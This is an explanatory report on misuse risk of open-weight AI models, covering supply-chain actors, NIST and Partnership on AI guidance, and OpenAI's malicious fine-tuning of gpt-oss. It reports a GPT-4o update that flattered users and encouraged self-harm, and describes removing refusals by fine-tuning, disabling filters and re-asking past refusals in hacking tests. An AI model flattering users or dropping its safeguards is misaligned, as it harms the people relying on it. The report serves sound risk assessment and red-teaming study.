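# Managing misuse risk when model weights are public: who can act, and what each actor can see

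## The actors between a model's training and its use, and what each can see

The AI model behind a chatbot or coding assistant is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can then run the model and change it. The developer, the organisation that first trains the model, decides who gets a copy. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, which means that Anthropic keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests to the models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, makes open-weight models called Kimi, whose weights it puts online for anyone to download.

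Publishing a model's weights changes who can deal with misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Anthropic can see requests to Claude and close accounts. Once Moonshot has published a model's weights, other people store the model, modify it, sell access to it and build products on it, and Moonshot sees little of what they do.

Many people call such models open source, but the term usually overstates what has been released. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves it for releases that include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the best-known definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. A Swiss public consortium did publish weights, data and training code together, which Tech.eu's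 *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes as unusual. Licences also vary. For example, the licence for Mistral Medium 3.5, from the French developer Mistral, has special terms tied to revenue. These differences matter less for misuse than one might expect, because someone who wants to run a model for fraud needs the weights but not the training data, and a licence is unlikely to stop them.

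### What publication changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published later that year. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b from the website Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back from people who have downloaded them. Hugging Face can delete its own copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can look for a copy that someone else has saved or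 posted elsewhere. Similarly, the developer can publish a corrected version, but users may keep the old one.

Publishing a model's weights also weakens safeguards, the measures meant to prevent misuse. Some safeguards run alongside the model, such as a filter that screens each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. The developer runs this filter on a closed service, but users who download the weights choose whether to run it, and Casper and colleagues call switching it off trivial.

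Other safeguards are in the weights themselves. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can remove that behaviour by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this has happened with ordinary, harmless data. Developers can make deliberate removal slower and more expensive, but Casper and colleagues think developers can't prevent it, because enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard.

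Some recent models had few safeguards to remove. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, set two Chinese open-weight models to hacking tasks and reported in July 2026 that safeguards hardly got in the way. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, mainly on reverse engineering, and the testers simply asked again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. These tests used the models as published, before any tampering.

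The last change is that the developer can no longer see how every copy of the model is used. Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It could do this because the requests had gone through its own systems. The developer of an open-weight model has no record of requests to copies that run elsewhere. It still has its documents, which *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) sorts into model cards (descriptions of the model), acceptable use policies and licences. A document can forbid a use, but it doesn't alert the developer when someone ignores it.

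### Why developers publish, and how to count the risk

The benefits of open weights come from the same loss of control. UK AISI notes that an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data back to a provider, can adapt it to a particular task, and pays only for computing. No provider can alter or withdraw the model it uses. Tse and colleagues group the benefits under outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. Safety research in particular benefits considerably, since some methods for studying a model's internals require the weights. Open-weight models also reach users whom a commercial service probably never would. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

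People disagree about how much open weights help defenders. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable capability. Anthropic did not sign. CBS News reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Part of the difficulty is that running a model on one's own hardware protects the privacy of a hospital's patient records and a fraudster's drafts alike.

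The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline, defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm, and measures it by both the probability and the size of the harm. Its guidelines apply to marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. For example, one more model that can write a convincing fake bank letter adds very little risk, while the first downloadable model that can break into a well-defended company network could add a great deal.

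Marginal risk is the right measure for judging a single release, but it can hide the risk that builds up over a series of releases. If each of ten releases raises the total risk by 5%, each increase looks tolerable, but the total ends up 63% higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this kind of accumulation. Evidence on the size of each increase is also poor. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relies on a 2024 assessment that found only thin evidence of marginal risk for the most cited kinds of misuse. That was a fair reason to be cautious about alarming claims in 2024, but the assessment considered models much weaker than today's.

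Residual risk is the risk that remains after an actor has applied its own safeguards. The developer of a closed model keeps most of this risk and can continue working to reduce it. If the weights are open, the risk passes to whoever handles the model next, often without any description of what the risk includes.

### How near open-weight models stand to closed ones

The gap between open and closed models matters because dangerous abilities have tended to appear first in closed models, where the developer can restrict them. UK AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

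In early December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December, was the leading American one. Other strong models included Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and Mistral Large 4. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, the weights of Mistral Large 4 came out at about the same time as Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

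*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models trail closed ones. For each open model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general capability index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier; the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both methods exclude unreleased models, so open models are probably further behind the best models in existence.

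For assessing misuse risk, a test of a particular dangerous skill is more informative than a general index. The AISI comparison of July 2026 used 70 short hacking tasks, graded from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. The institute also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute therefore puts the overall gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and the simulated networks had no active defenders.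 The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost roughly $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Those figures are out of date. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came close to the best closed models on popular benchmarks, but that a UK test found it far behind them in hacking. Closed models have also improved. In UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), those two OpenAI models broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled for the test. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.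 Open models that lag by about three months in general ability may therefore lag by more in hacking, and the July range should not be read as a forecast.

### One model's path to a harmful output

This case is invented, but each step is ordinary. A developer trains a language model, tests it, writes a model card and publishes the weights. The developer knows more than anyone else about how the model was made.

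The weights go to a model hub, a site where people can find and download models. Hugging Face, the largest hub, has 2.5 million public models and 13 million users, according to Tech.eu. The hub can see the files, the uploader's account and the number of downloads. For other information, it relies heavily on what uploaders choose to disclose, which is often little. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets.

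The next actor is the adapter, anyone who modifies a released model. In our example, the adapter fine-tunes the model on thousands of business letters to improve its tone, weakens its refusals in the process, and uploads the result. This modified version is called a derivative, and nobody has to tell the original developer that it exists. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) finds that AI still lacks the mature tools that ordinary software has for tracing dependencies, so a developer that discovers a flaw cannot easily list the derivatives that share it.

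An inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to their output, adds the derivative to its catalogue. One of its customers is a deployer, an organisation that builds a model into a product, in this case a tool for writing customer emails. A user of the tool requests a polite notice asking bank customers to confirm their account details. The provider receives this request under the deployer's account, mixed with thousands of others, and a real bank might make the same request. The deployer can also see that the user signed up yesterday, has no connection with a bank and has just uploaded a list of 40,000 addresses.

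The user then posts the notice on a social network, which is one kind of distribution platform. An app store that offers the email tool is another. The social network sees the message, the account behind it and, after a while, the complaints, but it can't reliably tell whether a model wrote the text, or which one. The victim, who has lost money, knows the most about the harm but almost nothing about the chain that led to it.

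Real cases often skip steps. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang mapped these roles for the nonprofit Partnership on AI in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* and stressed that the chain is not linear. The fraudster could have downloaded the derivative and run it at home, a practice called self-hosting, and then neither the provider nor the deployer would have been involved. The table shows what each actor can normally observe, assuming it holds only one role.

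| Actor | What it sees | What it cannot see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, design, its own test results; public reports after release | Requests to copies that others run; most modifications | Everything before release; afterwards its documents, its licence terms and the next model |
| Model hub | Uploaded files, uploader accounts, descriptions, download counts | Prompts and answers; what happens to a file after download | Whether and how it lists a model; its own copy |
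| Adapter | The base model, its own training data and tests | Usually the original training data; use of the derivative by others | The derivative's behaviour and built-in safeguards |
| Inference provider | Prompts, answers, customer accounts, volume of use | Often the end user and the purpose; what becomes of an answer | Its catalogue, its filters, a customer's access |
| Deployer | Its own users, their tasks, the tools the model can reach | The same person's activity in other products | Choice of model, instructions, tools, user accounts |
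| Distribution platform | Apps or outputs, the accounts behind them, complaints | Usually the model and the prompts | Visibility, removal, accounts |
| Self-hosting user | Every prompt, answer and modification of their own | Usually the original training data | The weights, the filters and the tools |
| Victim | The output and the harm | Usually the model and everyone who handled it | Very little, apart from reporting the harm |

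### Why visibility is not a single scale

These actors can't be ranked from best to worst informed, because they see different things. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an inference provider, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). At that volume, a provider might notice that fifty customers have sent nearly identical requests in a single night, a pattern that no deployer could find. It would still not know why they had sent them, and better filters would not by themselves tell it who the end users are. A deployer with two hundred users may know each one's job but never learn that somebody has tried the same trick on ten other products.

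This limit also applies to closed models. Tse and colleagues observe that companies that serve closed models can monitor use, but their view of what customers do with the answers "remains narrow". These companies still see every request to their models, which is much more than the developer of an open-weight model can see.

When a model is self-hosted, only the user can see how it is used. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that a model running on a customer's own machine, with no supervising network, leaves nothing for others to monitor jointly, and that any control would have to depend on the hardware. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) shows that people who run models locally still rely on Hugging Face to fetch and load them, so Hugging Face may see the download, the last event visible to anyone but the user. It learns only that someone took a copy, which millions of people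 do for good reasons.

Nobody knows how much use goes unseen in this way, but hardware limits it for the largest models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who hold the file cannot run it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. An ordinary user who wants the strongest open model will therefore probably go through an inference provider. A good deal of traffic does pass through intermediaries. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that directs requests to many providers, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the largest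 models is a risk mainly from well-resourced actors. Those actors are also the best able to avoid providers altogether. Smaller models keep improving, so hardware should offer less protection over time against any fixed level of capability.

One company may hold several roles at once. DeepSeek develops models, publishes the weights and also sells access to them. In July 2026 it charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. DeepSeek can see the prompts of customers who buy access from it, but not the prompts they send after switching to the cheaper provider, even though the model is the same. Hugging Face stores files for some users and runs models for others, and Srikumar and colleagues note that a hub which runs models can monitor use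 much as an application developer can. Meta has published models, run a chatbot and owned the social network where the outputs might end up. What such a company could have known about a given misuse depends on which of its services, if any, the user used.

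## Two published divisions of duties: the NIST draft guidelines and the Partnership on AI matrix

Two American documents, both voluntary, set out which of these actors should do what about misuse. One is NIST AI 800-1, a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government agency that publishes technical standards and guidance. The institute wrote the draft mainly for developers and extended it to the rest of the chain in January 2025. The other is a matrix from July 2024, in which the Partnership on AI assigned 15 measures to four kinds of actor.

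### The NIST draft

The draft covers "dual-use foundation models", a term from a 2023 executive order. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could pose a serious risk to public safety, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. The institute set seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, forecast what the model will be able to do and who might misuse it.
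2. Plan to manage that risk, with enough time and resources for the safeguards.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure misuse risk, by testing dangerous capabilities and attacking the safeguards.
5. Mitigate the risk before deployment, and change or delay the release if too much risk remains.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk.

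Under these objectives are 20 practices, each with recommendations and examples of documents that could show whether an organisation followed it.

The institute addressed its guidelines mainly to the initial developer because it knows most about a model's design and basic capabilities, can reduce the risk early for every later application, and controls how others first get the model. These reasons also hold for open-weight models, but they concern the period up to release. Objective 6 begins after release, when the developer of an open-weight model may know less about its use than a small company that has built a product on it.

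Other actors get shorter instructions in Section 3 of the draft. Compute providers, which supply the hardware, should protect weights from theft. Model hubs should adopt terms of service that reduce misuse and set up systems to monitor and report it. Adapters, application developers and deployers share one entry. They should start from the developer's information and then review all seven objectives if necessary, especially those on safeguards and monitoring. App stores and similar distribution platforms should set terms, monitor for misuse, and add safeguards to any model that people can run directly on the platform. Platforms that only carry outputs, such as social networks, can share information with the rest of the chain. The institute also briefly advises outside evaluators, academics, government agencies and the public.

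NIST does not appear to have finalised, replaced or formally withdrawn the draft, so the 2025 text is best treated as a detailed but unfinished proposal. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and a year later NIST's page announcing the second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, still presented it as the current version. A March 2026 addition to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) says the guidelines were an active initiative as of August 2025, though that evidence is not very recent. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order five days after the second draft came out, and the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the reference page *NIST AI 600-1*, NIST published a separate report in March 2026, AI 800-4, on gaps in monitoring after deployment. That report overlaps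 only with Objective 6 of the draft.

### What commenters wanted and what changed

The first draft, from July 2024, focused even more on developers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote in it that downstream developers, evaluators and others had important roles, but that "they are not the focus of this document". More than 70 experts commented on the draft.

SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, objected that developers can't measure misuse risk alone, because it depends heavily on who uses a model and how, and that they also need others' help to learn about misuse after release. SIIA thought Objective 5 would be extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for an open one, since the first draft advised developers to widen access only when they had adequately managed the risk. It also worried that lawmakers might turn voluntary advice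 into a legal duty that some developers could not perform, since Colorado had already drawn on NIST guidance in its AI law.

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI, made a similar complaint more sharply. It read the first draft as recommending that developers be able to withdraw access, monitor use and moderate a model's behaviour after release, and objected that this would involve them in running other people's businesses. In its best example, summarising a restaurant's lunch options and summarising threats from a terrorist organisation are the same technical task, but the context makes the risks very different. The deployer is often better placed than the developer to deal with those risks.

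This reading was a little unfair. The first draft already advised developers whose weights are widely available to look for other ways to detect patterns of misuse, and to plan how incidents will affect decisions about future models. But most of its advice on monitoring assumed a service that somebody could watch.

Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wanted open developers to do more before release. They proposed more extensive risk assessments for highly capable open models and recommended that developers not publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. They also asked for two-way communication between developers and the companies that build on their models.

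The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society (2024), two American nonprofits, wanted developers to tell deployers how fragile a model's safeguards are once someone adapts it, and how little a test of the base model may reveal about a finished product. For example, a model's tendency to flatter users might indicate a risk of manipulation if it gives political or personal advice, but hardly matters if it sets reminders. They also objected to the first draft's exclusion of bias, discrimination and hallucination, arguing that people can deliberately misuse a model to discriminate.

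The second draft added Section 3 and made marginal risk the explicit standard. NIST also described changes meant to make the advice proportionate and useful for developers of open models. The advice on deployment changed in substance. The first draft advised developers to pursue only deployments where they had adequately managed the risk, and it included cancellation as an option. The second says a developer who can't adequately manage the risk should "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed". It does not include the proposed rule against publishing the most capable model in existence.

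The AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy also welcomed the expanded guidance for other actors.

CDT (2025) called the second draft a marked improvement, but still wanted more use of independent experts, more useful documents and better privacy protection. The institute had weakened its advice on using independent experts between drafts. The first draft advised developers to rely on outside experts for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The second only lists independence as a factor to consider when choosing the team.

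CDT proposed that hubs such as Hugging Face establish norms for documenting how developers manage misuse risk. Hubs are well placed to do this because they can easily see when a document is missing. To protect privacy, CDT recommended monitoring methods that show the developer only anonymised, aggregated prompts. These methods would help only on a hosted service.

### Sorting the practices by the control they require

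The institute arranged its practices roughly in the order of a project, from forecasting to disclosure. The table keeps the draft's numbering but sorts the practices by what an actor must control to carry them out, which is more useful for open-weight models. Some practices appear twice because they combine several measures.

| Control required | Practice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only, before release | Forecast capabilities, describe likely attackers, assess the risk (1.1–1.3) | This work starts before training, when nobody else has the model |
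| | Choose safeguards and plan resources (2.1, 2.2) | Only the developer can change its own plans and budget |
| | Test capabilities (4.1) | Others can test later, but too late to prevent the release |
| | Build safeguards into the weights (part of 5.1) | The developer controls the original training and its data |
| | Estimate residual risk and decide on release (5.2, 5.3) | Nobody can reverse publication of the weights |
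| Continuing control of the weights or access | Assess and prevent theft (3.1, 3.2) | Theft hardly matters once anyone can download the file |
| | Withdraw the model, restore an earlier version or restrict who may use it (part of 6.2) | Copies elsewhere keep working |
| | Give selected researchers a version with fewer safeguards (part of 6.4) | This requires a version that the public doesn't have |
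| Any actor that runs the model | Attack the safeguards of the finished system (4.2) | Each system has its own filters and tools |
| | Filter requests and answers (part of 5.1); monitor for misuse (6.1) | Requests pass through the actor's own system |
| | Respond to incidents on its own service (rest of 6.2) | The actor can change filters or close accounts there |
| | Accept reports, protect good-faith researchers, pay for reported flaws, publish information (6.3, rest of 6.4, 6.5, 7.1–7.3) | These need a policy, staff and information, but not exclusive control of the weights |

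Capability testing is the hardest practice to assign. Anyone with the weights can test them, as UK AISI did with the Chinese models. But it belongs with the developer, who can test unfinished versions, change the training in response and decide not to publish. The same reasoning applies to filtering dangerous material out of the training data and to testing how dangerous an attacker could make the model by modifying it.

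The release decision also matters more when it can't be reversed. The institute recommends a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the real one, since people keep finding new ways to enhance a model or get around its safeguards. An open-weight developer can't later add a filter to copies that others hold, so its margin should cover improvements in attack methods for as long as people are likely to use the model.

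An adapter faces the same decision on a smaller scale. It can test a derivative and choose not to upload it, but it can't undo the release of the base model.

A rollback removes a dangerous version from use only if the actor controls every copy, so it is not among the practices that any actor can perform. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, no other company could continue to offer it. An inference provider that serves an open-weight model can return to an earlier version or drop the model, but this affects only its own customers, who can switch to another provider or download the weights.

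The practices in the last group are still possible after the weights are published, but different organisations have to carry them out. An inference provider may do the filtering while a deployer investigates the user, and the developer learns what happened only if one of them tells it.

### What Appendix B leaves the developer

Appendix B of the draft lists six kinds of measure against misuse, and most are of little use once the weights are public. A developer can improve training only for its next model. Staged release ends when the weights are published, and by then it is too late to stop developing the model. The institute notes that options to roll back a published model or prevent its further sharing are "severely limited". The developer can still block harmful requests on its own service, if it has one.

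One recommendation, specific to publicly available weights, is that the developer should maintain a feedback mechanism for reports of misuse and work with hubs to deal with versions that people distribute to increase misuse. Most victims won't know which model was involved, so useful reports will probably come from researchers, hubs and companies that run the model.

The developer can also help strengthen defences outside the model. The institute suggests working with security professionals to repair vulnerable infrastructure, with scientists to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and with other organisations to protect people against AI-enabled fraud. Unlike the other measures in the appendix, these can work whatever model the attacker used and wherever it ran.

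If a bank discovers that fraudsters are using a derivative of a developer's model, the developer can ask the hub to remove the derivative, help banks recognise the fraudulent messages and train its next model differently, but the fraudsters will still have their copy. Objective 6 of the NIST draft includes planning for changes to the next model when the developer can't reduce access.

### The Partnership on AI matrix

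The Partnership on AI covered the whole chain from the start. In April 2024 it held a workshop with GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* reports that 50 experts from industry, academia and civil society took part. In July, the same month as NIST's first draft, Srikumar and colleagues published the resulting matrix, which they called an initial consensus.

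For each of 15 measures, the matrix names the actors with primary responsibility and marks other possible roles with a question mark, meaning "merits exploration". The table combines the matrix with the longer descriptions in the appendix. "Deployer" here means the Partnership's "app developers", which include some companies that sell access to hosted models.

| Aim | Measure | Primary responsibility | Merits exploration |
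|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Source and filter training data responsibly | Developer | Adapter |
| | Conduct internal and external evaluations | Developer | Adapter, deployer |
| | Disclose that content is AI-generated | Developer, deployer | |
| | Provide guidance and tools for downstream use | Developer | Adapter, hub |
| | Publish a licence that forbids harmful uses | Developer | |
| | Moderate hosted models | Hub | |
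| | Add safeguards for a particular use | Adapter, deployer | |
| | Release in stages | Developer | |
| | Build durable safeguards into the model | Developer | Adapter |
| | Add a digital signature or fingerprint to the model | Developer | |
| Detect | Monitor misuse and user feedback | Developer, deployer | Adapter, hub |
| | Set up channels for reporting incidents | Developer, hub, deployer | Adapter |
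| Respond | Enforce consequences for violations | Hub, deployer | |
| | Plan for incidents and for withdrawing a model | Developer, hub | Adapter |
| | Develop and follow standards for transparency reports | Developer, hub, deployer | |

The workshop left ten allocations unsettled, and seven of them concern adapters. Adapters are best able to preserve or remove a model's refusals, yet they have primary responsibility for only one measure, adding safeguards for a particular use. Srikumar and colleagues explain that this part of the chain is still changing rapidly and suggest that it may need closer attention from policymakers as it matures.

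NIST avoids the question by putting adapters and deployers in the same entry. The Partnership separates them, which is better because an adapter who only uploads a derivative has no users to watch. NIST's guidelines are broader in other respects. They include advice for compute providers and distribution platforms, which the Partnership includes in its map of the chain but not in its matrix. They also cover forecasting before training and protecting the weights from theft.

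The Partnership includes licences, fingerprints and watermarks (hidden signals that identify AI-generated content), none of which appear in NIST's Appendix B. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that these measures have weaknesses. Usually only the rights holder can enforce a licence. In 2024, developers could not build watermarks into a language model's weights, and someone who runs the model independently can leave out a watermark that separate software adds. These measures may help trace careless users but are unlikely to stop a determined attacker.

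The November 2024 version of Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, written for open models, again distributes responsibilities across the chain.

### Whether the actors can see enough to perform their duties

Both schemes give developers a role in monitoring after release. Srikumar and colleagues suggest following public forums and social media, and the AI Alliance mentions media reports as well. Developers can learn from these sources about people who boast of removing a model's refusals, but not about fraudsters who don't discuss what they do.

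NIST also suggests that developers ask their distribution channels for monitoring and information. This works best where the developer has a contract with the company that runs the model. Anyone can serve an open-weight model without telling its developer, so the developer may not know whom to ask.

Actors may not always need to see content to deal with misuse. Srikumar and colleagues compare open models with encrypted messaging, where studies found that companies could often deal with abuse without reading messages. The comparison is useful for hubs and inference providers, which have user accounts and receive complaints. It is less useful for developers, who, unlike messaging companies, have no account to suspend when someone downloads the weights from elsewhere.

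The Partnership's scheme is more precise than NIST's about what hubs should do. NIST asks hubs to monitor and report evidence of misuse, but does not distinguish between storing a model and running it. Srikumar and colleagues recommend that hubs monitor use directly when they run the model, and that they respond to reports of abuse and make dangerous versions harder to find when users download it. They point out that enforcement depends on user logins, so it works better on people who upload models than on those who download them.

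The NIST draft guidelines are less convincing on transparency reports. They acknowledge that perhaps nobody can monitor models that people run locally, but then suggest that hubs, rather than developers, should consider publishing the reports in such cases. A hub can report how many models it removed and how often people downloaded them, but it knows no more than the developer about how many local users committed fraud.

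Inference providers see far more, but neither scheme gives them their own category. A company that only serves open-weight models through an API (a connection through which other software sends requests) might count under NIST's scheme as a compute provider, whose main task is to protect the weights. It might also count as a distribution platform, which should filter requests and monitor for misuse. In the Partnership's scheme, it could be a hosting service or an application developer. Both schemes include the necessary duties, but a provider would have to work out which ones apply to it.

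Deployers' duties best match what they can see, because they know their users and choose the tools. But they may lack information from further up the supply chain. If the developer doesn't document how easily fine-tuning weakens refusals, a deployer might choose a derivative model and rely on a safeguard that no longer works. NIST recommends that developers share the steps deployers should take, but this answers only part of CDT and Data & Society's criticism, because a list of steps may not show how fragile the safeguards are.

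Adapters who accidentally weaken a model could find out by retesting it before they upload it. Those who remove refusals on purpose already know, and a voluntary guideline is unlikely to change their minds.

When a distribution platform such as a social network sees a fraudulent message, it can remove the message and warn other platforms about the account that sent it. NIST also wants distribution platforms to share information along the AI supply chain, but a platform that can't identify the model that generated a message won't know which developer or inference provider to inform.

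The NIST draft gives compute providers little to do once the weights are public, since there is nothing left to keep secret. Schuett and colleagues had suggested that these companies also check the identity of customers behind large training runs and keep records for later investigations, but the second draft's advice to compute providers includes neither. Such records could help investigators trace someone who rented hardware to modify or run a dangerous model, but not someone who used their own.

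If users host the model themselves, the remaining chances to prevent harm come when they need something from outside, such as a DNA order that a supplier can screen or a transfer that a bank can stop.

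## What only the developer can do before release: testing gpt-oss and filtering training data

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can test how dangerous other people could make the model, and it can filter dangerous material out of the training data. Nobody else can do either before release without the developer's help. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in 2025 are the fullest public example of this kind of testing. The research project Deep Ignorance, published the same month, is the fullest example of filtering.

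### Why OpenAI built a more dangerous gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the model as released. A determined attacker will modify the model first, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence of what that attacker could eventually get from the weights.

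The team, all at OpenAI, therefore built the kind of model they feared someone else would build. They started from a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They produced one version that no longer refused requests, and others that they also trained to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. They call this malicious fine-tuning and did not release the resulting weights.

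In testing gpt-oss, OpenAI imagined an adversary who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit is sensible because someone who could train such a model wouldn't need OpenAI's, and someone with fewer resources would probably achieve less than OpenAI did in the test.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues studied biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far below the level of concern and a little more training was unlikely to change that. They also did not study everyday misuse such as fraud.

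The team compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what someone might get by tricking the public version. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

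### What the tests found

The refusals gave no lasting protection. The team reduced the refusal rate to nearly zero while the model kept its scores on general benchmarks.

The biology results were mixed. The table compares the version that the team had trained for biology with the other models.

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
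| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | Too close to all three to separate |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failed experiments, using unpublished instructions | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

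SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It beat the expert baseline on long written answers but remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions, even though the team had trained it specifically for that. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and better use of a web browser.

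The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity. The team used capture-the-flag problems, which require breaking into a program to find a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level problems, the model's score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The team also tested models on five simulated networks, where every model scored zero unless it received hints. The model misjudged time limits, used tools badly and gave up on promising approaches.

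An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer, but on a live network they would probably attract attention.

### How marginal risk entered the decision

Because OpenAI could not intervene effectively after publication, Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than the company had in earlier releases. They reasoned that even the modified gpt-oss was, on the whole, no more capable than o3, which was below High. On most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. They concluded that publication might slightly increase the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance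 it. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

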